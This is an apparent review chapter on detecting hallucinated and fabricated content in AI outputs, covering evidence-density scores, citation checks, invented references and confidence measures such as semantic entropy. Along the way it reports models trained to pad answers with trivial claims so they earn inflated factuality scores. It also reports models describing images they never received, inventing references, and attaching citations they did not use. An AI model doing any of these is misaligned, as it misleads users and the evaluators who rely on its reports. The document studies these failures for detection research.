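Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 200 answers from GPT-4o-mini. Of the questions, 150 came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions, and 50 came from FreshQA, chosen because they concern recent events. GPT-4o, a larger model, labeled 41 of the answers as hallucinated. The table gives the AUC for the full score and for each of its parts, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

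| | All (41 of 200 hallucinated) | TruthfulQA (38 of 150) | FreshQA (3 of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Consistency term alone | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Full score | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Evidence alone did no better than guessing, and in every column the consistency term did better alone than combined with evidence. Even alone, the consistency term was a weak detector, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.69. The intervals for the other two scores on the full set include 0.5.

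The dramatic results in the FreshQA column are weak evidence because they rest on only three hallucinated answers, each of which determines a third of the AUC. The labels are also doubtful, because GPT-4o judged the FreshQA answers from memory, without reference answers, and the questions concerned events it may not have known about.

Mixing the two sets also distorts the overall figure of 0.47. TruthfulQA answers had higher scores on average (0.79 against 0.64) but were hallucinated far more often (25% against 6%), so pooling them with FreshQA makes higher scores appear to predict hallucination. Within TruthfulQA, the AUC for evidence alone was still only 0.54, barely above chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that many web pages support popular misconceptions.

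They also see the lower average on recent events as a strength, since the score seems to reflect how settled a topic is. But answer length could explain at least part of the difference. The TruthfulQA answers averaged 98 words and the FreshQA answers 54, and longer answers contain more claims for the formula to add up.

The audit covered wrong answers to ordinary questions, with nothing missing from the model's input, so it is only indirect evidence about fabricated observations. There is little reason to expect better results for them, though, since an invented finding about a private X-ray has even less connection to what a web search returns.

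### What readers do with a density display

A correct density signal can help readers a great deal. Zhang and colleagues recruited 81 people online to read three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some texts were accurate, and others contained fluent inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty". Each person read one text with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one beside a panel that showed how many claims had support. They rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

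| Display | False texts | True texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Density panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a label, readers could not tell the true texts from the false ones. The panel separated them clearly, but Zhang and colleagues had set it by hand to show high density for every true text and none for every false one. A reader who ignored the text and copied the panel would have made no mistakes. The experiment shows that people follow such a panel, so Zhang and colleagues call the result an upper bound. If the panel displayed the score from their audit, readers who followed it could trust fabrications more.

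A smaller weakness in the design is that only the matcha text appeared in a false version beside the panel, so the low rating of 3.93 may partly reflect that text.

### Padding with trivial claims

Anyone who knows that a system counts verified claims can add claims that are certain to pass. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that earns a perfect FActScore by repeating ten times that he is human.

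They also showed that models can learn to do this. They wrote a few biographies full of obvious statements and a few full of repetition, used these as examples to generate more, and trained two small models on the results. Ordinary biographies from one of the models, Mistral-7B, had a FActScore of 54%. The score was 83% after training on obvious statements and 78% after training on repetition. GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little information about most people, reached 82% after training on obvious statements.

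In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half the supported claims in a set of biographies and then added sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to check. It gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is, given a list of truisms such as "this person exists":

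weight = −log P(claim | truisms)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3.0. Core then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, provided no claim in it entails another. For example, Core drops "Michael Collins was a pilot" if the set already contains the claim that he piloted the Apollo 11 command module. Subtracting a small amount from each weight also removes the near-certain claims.

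With Core, the ordinary biographies scored 50%, the obvious ones 36% and the repetitive ones 22%, while GPT-2's obvious biographies scored below 1%. On a set of medical questions, however, the filter also lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83% to 71%. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that Core stops every form of padding, and it depends on other models to estimate entailment and surprise.

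Padding can include informative claims as well as truisms. Suppose the model adds 15 well-sourced textbook statements about pneumonia to the invented X-ray report. The share of verified claims rises from 0 of 5 to 15 of 20, or 75%. Core would remove a statement such as "pneumonia affects the lungs", but probably not the recommended dose of an antibiotic, which is specific, informative and true but irrelevant to whether this patient has pneumonia.

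### Loosely related sources

Padding an answer with references is easy, and many readers seem to like it. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes by people who compared two answers from AI search systems, and found that users tended to favour the answer with more citations. For a sample of about 800 conversations, an automated check sorted the citations by whether the page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with users' preferences (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29), where zero means no association. These are correlations, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted the votes.

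Experts reading about their own subject appear more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions and found a clear preference for relevant and correctly placed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, controlling for answer length and some other features. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, whereas the same increase in their diversity raised it by 1.8 points. A separate set of 169 comparisons gave results in the same direction.

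Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four language models, which could not open the cited sources. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. The same increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points when the models judged, against 1.8 when the researchers did. A model that spread its references over many unrelated papers could therefore be rated higher by such a judge without giving it anything to check. Zhang and colleagues' cubed match ratio guards against some of this, but as the X-ray example shows, a page can match every keyword and still be irrelevant.

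### Invented detail

People find detail persuasive because someone who can say where the shadow lies on an X-ray has presumably looked at it. Models can produce such detail without an image. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, Gemini-2.5-Pro described a nonexistent photograph of a retina and placed its haemorrhages between the optic disc and the macula. Gemini-3-Pro specified the type of a nonexistent MRI scan and located a stroke in the territory of a particular artery. It also invented a molecule and worked through a four-step procedure to name it.

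Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the descriptions models write without an image and those they write from real images. A detector that treats detail as evidence would therefore accept the invented descriptions too. Treating unusual precision as suspicious might catch the exact count of 98 people in an imaginary crowd, but it would also flag a correct reading of a real licence plate.

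The wording may still help to identify mirages. *Mirage Probes* trained a simple word-based classifier to recognise them and found that it did less well than classifiers that use the model's internal activations, which users of commercial systems generally cannot access.

### Length as a signal

Answer length can rival much more elaborate detectors, and measuring it doesn't require extracting claims or searching for sources. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated several methods on three sets of factual questions, using answers from two small open models. Wrong answers tended to be longer. For Mistral-7B, the length of a single answer had an AUC of 0.69, equal to Eigenscore, which analyses the model's internal states, and better than perplexity (0.64), which measures how improbable the model found its own words. The best method, semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of ten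 sampled answers, reached 0.73.

Length did somewhat worse for Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.67 against 0.78 for the best method. Measuring how much length varied across ten answers raised the score to 0.75. Some elaborate methods may work partly because they track length, since Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

The link may exist because every further claim is another chance to be wrong. Min and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of biographies than in the earlier ones. This complicates the use of Provenance Density, which tends to rise with answer length.

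However, the labels may exaggerate the effect. *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer to a trivia question. That label would be wrong when an input is missing, because "I can't see an image" is then the right reply.

Automated judges can also penalise length directly. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared such judges with human labels on 900 answers. When they asked GPT-5.4 whether a short reference answer supported everything in the response, it wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 sound answers, often because they added correct details that the reference lacked. When they told it to flag only contradictions and false specifics, it wrongly flagged 76. In a separate test, removing the extra details cut the false-positive rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.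 A study that uses a strict judge to label its answers will find longer answers worse, even if the additions are true.

*The Illusion of Progress* covers short factual answers from small models. An invented X-ray report follows the same format as a genuine one and can be just as long, so there is little reason to expect the paper's result to carry over to mirages.

### Who gets flagged wrongly

Scores that add up evidence are most biased against short correct answers. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies "Canberra", Zhang and colleagues' program discards the reply because it has fewer than five tokens, and the score is zero. Even a full sentence with three excellent sources scores no higher than 0.63. Dividing by the number of claims removes this bias, but then a one-claim answer drops from 1 to 0 if a single reference is missing.

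New findings have few sources because few people have had time to write about them. Zhang and colleagues call this the cold-start problem and warn that readers may take "unverified" to mean "untrue". The same applies to knowledge that rarely reaches the web, such as oral histories and material in languages with few speakers.

Direct observations are the hardest case for a detector of fabricated perception, because it must avoid flagging the genuine ones. Readers can't look up on a website whether this patient's heart is of normal size, or whether a sensor read 41 degrees this morning. If a clinic flagged every report with fewer than one source for every two claims, it would flag a genuine X-ray reading and pass an invented one that cited five guidelines.

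## Evidence that does not support the claim

Counting sources does not show whether any of them supports the answer. An entailment check compares each cited source with the claim. It would reject the invented X-ray report even though the guideline it cites is real. It cannot catch a claim that the source supports but that the model got from somewhere else.

### How the check works

A program splits the answer into claims and pairs each one with its citation. This takes some guesswork, because a reference at the end of a paragraph may belong to the last sentence or to all of them. The program then fetches the source and, if it is long, searches it for the passage closest to the claim. Finally, a language model judges whether the passage entails the claim. Some checkers use a small model trained only for this task, called natural language inference (NLI). Others give the passage and the claim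 to a general-purpose model with written instructions.

People can also check whether evidence supports a claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) told annotators to accept a statement if a typical listener would agree with the sentence "According to [the cited pages], [the statement]."

For the invented finding of a small pleural effusion on the right, the closest passage in the guideline might advise doctors to look for effusions in patients with pneumonia. That passage also mentions effusions, but it would be just as true if this user had none, so it doesn't entail the finding.

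Support is only one of four things a reader may want to know about a citation.

| Question | How to answer it | The guideline in the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in an index or open the link | Yes |
| Is it on the topic? | Compare the subject matter | Yes, for the diagnosis |
| Does it support this claim? | Judge entailment | No |
| Did the model use it? | Change or remove the source and ask again | Unknown |

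Search tools are good at finding pages on a topic, which is one reason irrelevant citations are rarer than unsupported claims. Many convert texts into lists of numbers and rank pages by how similar their numbers are to the query's. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y. A trial that found a benefit and a trial that found none both mention X and Y, so both rank highly, although the second refutes the claim.

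### References that do not exist

Models without web access often invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title the model gave matched no paper in four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

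Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was still wrong about half the time, usually because the model got the first author right and made up the others. The test may have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference, and some may have no suitable real paper to cite.

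Web search reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the links given by ten systems from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The paper treats these as links that never existed, although a real page that vanished before the archive saved it would look the same. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. Whether a source exists is therefore the easiest of the four questions to automate.

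Invented references now also appear in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. Because some real references always fail to match, the study used the failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. It estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Among bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the journal versions.

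*Hallucination Detector* (2026) summarises a separate audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. The audit found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Tools that look for fake references make errors in both directions. In *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a commercial checker from GPTZero passed 129 of 467 fake references collected from real manuscripts. Under *CiteAudit*'s own rule, a reference passes only if its title, authors, venue, year and link all match the record, with some leeway for name formats and for preprints that later appeared in journals. This rule counts a real paper cited with a wrong co-author as fake, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented the source.

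### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise how well citations support an answer. They describe the answer and differ from a detector's recall and precision.

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that count as support ÷ all citations

A citation counts as support if it fully supports its statement on its own. Under the rule in Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of search engines, a citation that supports only part of a statement also counts if no single citation fully supports the statement but its citations together do. Suppose a chatbot answers a general question about pneumonia with four sentences and five citations, labelled A to E.

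| Sentence | What the citations contain |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs. | A states this in full. B states only that pneumonia is an infection. |
| Both bacteria and viruses can cause it. | C covers only bacteria. D covers only viruses. |
| An early case may not show on an X-ray. | E explains how X-ray machines work. |
| Most patients recover within weeks. | No citation |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so citation recall is 50%. A counts towards precision, but B does not because A already covers the whole sentence. C and D both count because neither is enough alone. E does not count because it supports nothing. Citation precision is therefore 3/5, or 60%.

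The 2023 study put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines, and human annotators found an average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. Those products have since changed or closed. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced a benchmark, ALCE, that automates both measures with an NLI model. To compute recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a sentence and tests whether together they entail it. To compute precision, it discards any citation that cannot support the sentence alone if the other citations support it without that one. ALCE would give the same 50% and 60% here if the NLI model made no mistakes.

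### Working links and unsupported claims

Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, all at PwC, 2026) tested 14 models in this role on 130 questions from two public benchmarks. A program extracted each claim with its citation and opened the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and, separately, whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table covers six of the models.

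| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims citing them. A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages will therefore overestimate how much of the report those pages support. GPT-5.4 had the best links of the six models but nearly the worst support.

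Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could call tools such as web search. This table shows the share of claims with support.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models become worse at matching facts to their source pages as the number of sources grows. That explanation fits Claude's steady decline better than GPT-5.4's results, which fell by 33 points between two and ten calls, changed little up to 100 calls, and then fell again.

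These percentages do not measure fabrication directly, because a claim scored zero if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The judge's errors also affect the percentages. For example, suppose sources support 70 of 100 claims, and the judge wrongly fails one in five of those and wrongly passes one in ten of the others. It would pass 56 + 3 = 59 claims, 11 fewer than the sources support. Onweller and colleagues manually reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it, but they do not report how often the judge agreed with people.

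Two rules for pairing claims with citations may also lower the scores. A citation at the end of a passage applies to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The program also tests each citation separately, so a sentence that combines information from two pages can fail against both. Under that rule, C and D in the pneumonia example would both fail. If a model with more tool calls combines more sources in each sentence, its support score could fall with no change in accuracy.

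Some of the percentages also seem to be based on few claims. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls could be 11 claims out of 14, and Claude's figures at ten calls are consistent with a total of 39 claims. The published percentages of questions that produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

The gap between relevance and support is too large for moderate judging errors to explain. Rasheed and colleagues also cite another benchmark, DeepTRACE, which measured citation accuracy at 40% to 80%. The exact ranking of models and the size of the drop with more searching are less certain.

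### Where citation errors arise

An unsupported citation may mean that the model invented the content, or that it found the content on one page and cited another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, separated these cases in three open-source research systems. In these systems, searcher agents summarise web pages, researcher agents turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences only with that agent's input. They counted a sentence as a hallucination if the input did not fully support it. For the remaining sentences, they checked whether the agent had relied on uncited material, left out the citation or cited only some of the necessary sources.

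In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors, or roughly a quarter of all errors, were hallucinations. The rest of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, in which it had received the information but lost track of the source. A reader who follows such a citation finds no support and may wrongly conclude that the system made the claim up.

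Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sentences. The AI-Q searcher made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences when it summarised all the results of a search together. This supports Onweller and colleagues' suspicion that merging sources is the difficult part.

Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes raised AI-Q's citation recall by about five points. The study used only 20 research tasks, and its automated labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

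### When the evidence is an image

For a report on an X-ray, the evidence is the film, so the checker needs either the film or an accurate description of it.

A text-only checker can test claims about an image against a written caption, but it can confirm only what the caption mentions. If the caption reads "frontal chest X-ray, lungs clear", the claim that the heart is normal in size fails the check, even if the X-ray plainly shows it.

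The caption must also come from a system that received the film. If the upload failed and the model that invented the report also writes the caption, the caption may well describe the same consolidation and effusion. It would then entail both findings, and the check would pass them.

A checker that looks at the image does not rely on the caption, but if the image never arrived, the checker may invent one, just as the first model did. Ordinary software should therefore confirm that a file arrived before any model judges the report, although this would not catch a misrouted scan.

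An image can also support a model's claim even if the model ignored the image. In the earlier pneumothorax example, if a model always answered "no", a perfect checker that examined every film would still pass 90 of its 100 answers.

### Citations added after the answer

The same thing happens with text when a model answers from memory and then attaches a source that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents and gives them to the model along with the question.) They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced it. If a model can already answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it can cite a document that confirms this without having used the document, and the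 citation would look the same if it had.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to cite its sources, for post-rationalization. They had it answer questions from five retrieved passages, then added a short phrase from each answer, usually two to four words, to a different passage and asked again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was on an unrelated subject.

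Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with smaller models and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. For the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, the citation switched in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

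The control also showed that one version of the test is misleading. In that version, Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in passages that the model already cited for something else, and reported a rate of 55%. When Khan and Bhuyan ran their own version, the model cited such passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them.

Both experiments show that matching words can lead the model to cite a source. They are weaker evidence that the model didn't use the original source when it wrote the answer. It may have learned about Ledger from the article and used word matching only to choose the citation.

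Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models use their sources. They changed a fact everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If a date was changed from 1982 to 1955, a model that answered 1955 had used the passages, and one that still answered 1982 had relied on memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. The four larger models still gave citations for 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as they did for claims that came from the passages.

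The rates depend on how large the change is. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the date moved by two to five years, and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B responded in a third way, which is arguably what a careful reader would want: it gave the altered value, stated the one it remembered and warned that the source seemed wrong.

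Abbas and colleagues found that entailment scores could not show whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, testing each claim against its cited passage gave an AUC of 0.53, close to chance. They attribute this to the model's tendency to choose a citation that agrees with its answer.

In this experiment, however, no passage agreed with the remembered answer, because the researchers had removed the original value from all of them. A good checker should have rejected those claims, but the NLI models did not detect the different date. The explanation fits ordinary use better, where the passage and the model's memory may both give 1982. Even a perfect checker then finds support, and its result does not show which one the answer came from.

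The check therefore cannot expose an agent that claims to have read a guideline but correctly recalls its advice from training.

### Judges that look at the wrong words

General-purpose models can misjudge answers by focusing on prominent terms. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of what they call scientific confabulation from 1,001 answers on r/AskScience, a moderated science forum on Reddit. They made each answer false by negating a statement or replacing a term. In one, they changed "DNA" to "RNA" in a sentence about copying errors. Nine models had to judge whether answers contained an error and mark where it was.

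GPT-4o judged 67% of answers correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. When the models marked the wrong words, 61% of their choices were unrelated to the error, and many were technical terms or names that stood out. Over 90% of the wrong choices shared no characters with the real error. Larger models did only somewhat better, with unrelated choices making up 67% of mistakes for the smallest Gemma model and 52% for the largest.

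A judge that relies on matching medical terms could accept "right pleural effusion" in a report when the source has "left pleural effusion". It could also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so its explanation isn't a reliable guide to what needs correcting.

ReFACT is harder than an entailment check in one respect, because the judge models were given no source to check against. Those models are also well behind current ones. The benchmark therefore shows one way judges fail, but not how often a current model fails when given the right passage.

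### How unsupported content passes

A vague claim is easy to support. "The lungs show some markings" fits almost any chest X-ray, but "There is consolidation in the right lower lobe" would be false of most. A model that replaces specific findings with vague ones will score higher on support but give the user less information, and a checker that weights all claims equally will not detect the loss.

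A checker is more likely to accept an unsupported claim when the source is long. Suppose it compares the claim with every passage in a document, accepts the claim if any passage seems to support it, and has a 1% chance of being wrong about each passage. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in 200 passages is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real errors are probably not independent, but an unsupported claim is still more likely to pass if it cites a 300-page manual than if it cites a single paragraph, and the manual is harder for a reader to check.

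Systems can score well on citation tests by copying their sources. In a test on the ALCE benchmark, using the top search result as the answer and citing it as its own source earned almost perfect citation scores. The problem showed up only in the separate tests of fluency and correctness. The 2023 study of search engines found that answers with more accurate citations tended to seem less useful to annotators, and suggested that some engines may have been copying sentences from their sources that did not address the question.

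Citations for statements that nobody needed to check can also raise a response's score. Wallat and colleagues describe a model that was asked how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. It cited several documents for the title and for the fact that the book is a novel, but none for its answer of three months. Those citations would still raise the response's average precision.

Sources can also be wrong. An entailment check tests whether the claim follows from the page, so an answer that repeats the page's error passes. Rasheed and colleagues warn that fabricated papers have reached Google Scholar, where other systems can find and cite them. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing its title, so an invented title could pass if enough authors had copied it.

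### How sound claims fail

Rewording can cause a false alarm. If a source gives a population of 64.5 million and the answer gives "about 65 million", the claim is a fair summary, but a strict judge may treat the two numbers as a mismatch. A report written for a patient may use "collapsed lung" where the source has "pneumothorax", and a judge that does not connect the terms will flag a clear and accurate sentence.

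Valid inference from several sources is harder to check. One page may give a country's population and another its area, and dividing population by area gives a density that neither page states. A checker that tests each page separately will find no support for that figure.

Even when a checker evaluates sources together, it can mark a useful citation as unnecessary. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two citations, where the NLI model classified one as supporting the whole sentence. ALCE therefore marked the other as redundant, although it properly supported one of the sentence's two claims. *ALiiCE* splits sentences into smaller claims to avoid this.

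Claims that something is absent pose a similar problem. No single passage shows that a scientific paper lacks a particular experiment, so the checker must read the whole paper. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) inserted false statements into reviews of machine-learning papers and tested whether existing verifiers could find them by consulting the papers. On whole reviews, four specialised verifiers scored no more than 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. General verifiers often mistook legitimate criticism for hallucination. A general-purpose model given retrieved passages and a few worked examples scored 0.61 on single sentences, so the task is difficult but possible.

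Sometimes the checker can't access the evidence. Websites often block automated visitors, and paywalls may hide all but the abstract. In the study of 2025 systems and their links, 7% to 17% of the links from three search models returned an "access forbidden" error, mostly from academic publishers. When the researchers opened a sample of these blocked links in a real browser, 99.7% worked. If a source exceeds the NLI model's input limit, the program may also cut off the part that contains the evidence. Recording these cases as "could not check" avoids mislabeling them as fabrications, although someone still has to read the source.

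Citation recall depends partly on whether the metric's developers require sources for common knowledge. The 2023 study required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Hirsch and colleagues first discarded sentences that a language model classified as needing no citation. If the four-sentence answer on pneumonia gained two uncited sentences saying that people breathe with their lungs and that hospitals treat sick people, its citation recall would fall from 50% to 33% under the 2023 rule but probably stay at 50% with the filter.

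## Confidence that the evidence does not warrant

The third heuristic compares an answer's confidence with the evidence for it and flags answers that are too confident. For example, a model that has examined a clear X-ray can reasonably state that there is fluid around the user's right lung, but a model that received no X-ray cannot, even if the fluid is there. To apply this heuristic, a program must first measure confidence, but researchers use that word for several quantities that can differ for the same answer.

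### Four measures of confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is its wording. "There is a small effusion" is more confident than "there may be a small effusion", and a program can search for hedges or a second model can judge the tone. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 in this example. In a related method, P(True), researchers show the model its own answer and measure the probability it assigns to the word "True".

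Finally, a program can ask the same question several times and measure how closely the answers agree. The table uses made-up figures to show how the four measures might differ for one sentence in the invented report, "There is a small right pleural effusion."

| Measure | What the program needs | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The answer | No hedge |
| Stated percentage | One more reply from the model | 85% |
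| Token probability | The model's output probabilities | 0.71 per token |
| Agreement | Several more answers | 4 of 10 report an effusion |

A model's stated confidence may depend little on the reasoning that precedes it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) covers image models that write an analysis and then rate, from 0 to 10, their confidence in what they saw. The researchers varied parts of the analysis and measured how much the probabilities of the different ratings shifted. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, these probabilities hardly changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. In a version trained to give better-calibrated ratings, the share was higher, at 70% to 79%.

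### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be correct. To measure this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
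|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 percentage points

A low calibration error does not make confidence useful for finding mistakes. This model got 70 of the 100 questions right. If it had given a confidence of 70% for every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but the AUC would have been 0.5 because right and wrong answers would have had the same confidence.

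### A calibrated guess about a missing film

Unlike calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy, the heuristic compares confidence with the available evidence. Suppose 100 users ask whether their X-ray shows a pneumothorax, but every upload fails. Each time, the model replies with 90% confidence that the X-ray shows none. If 90 of the users have no pneumothorax, the model's calibration error is zero even though it received no X-rays.

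The 90% is a fair estimate of the chance that a user's lungs are intact, because collapsed lungs are uncommon in this group, but the model wrongly presents it as a reading of the film. It could have given the same figure without fabricating anything by writing that no film had arrived and that about 90% of similar patients have no pneumothorax. Conversely, a model that reads every film correctly but reports only 60% confidence is badly calibrated, though it hasn't invented an observation.

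False evidence can also raise confidence. In tests on general-knowledge questions, correct information in the prompt raised both accuracy and confidence, while misleading information often led to confident wrong answers. Asadi and colleagues found that adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to their prompts made models more likely to describe absent images, and this line may work in a similar way.

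### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of agreement is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used to predict when a model would be wrong. The model answers the same question ten times, with only the random seed changed. Another model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore belong together. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculates

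semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the program can use the share of answers in each group, which works about as well.

Suppose a user asks what an X-ray shows in the right lower lobe. Of ten answers, seven report consolidation, two report clear lung and one reports a nodule. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

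Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.70 for P(True). The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old.

Long answers need extra steps because two reports can agree on some points and differ on others. The program splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. For the claim about the effusion in the invented X-ray report, one question might be "Is there fluid around either lung?" The program then asks the model each question three more times and averages the entropy over the questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and it worked better than asking the model whether each claim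 was likely to be true.

The method is deliberately limited to what Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulation", meaning answers that are wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, for errors that persist however the question is worded. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help with errors that a model makes consistently.

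### Errors that repeat

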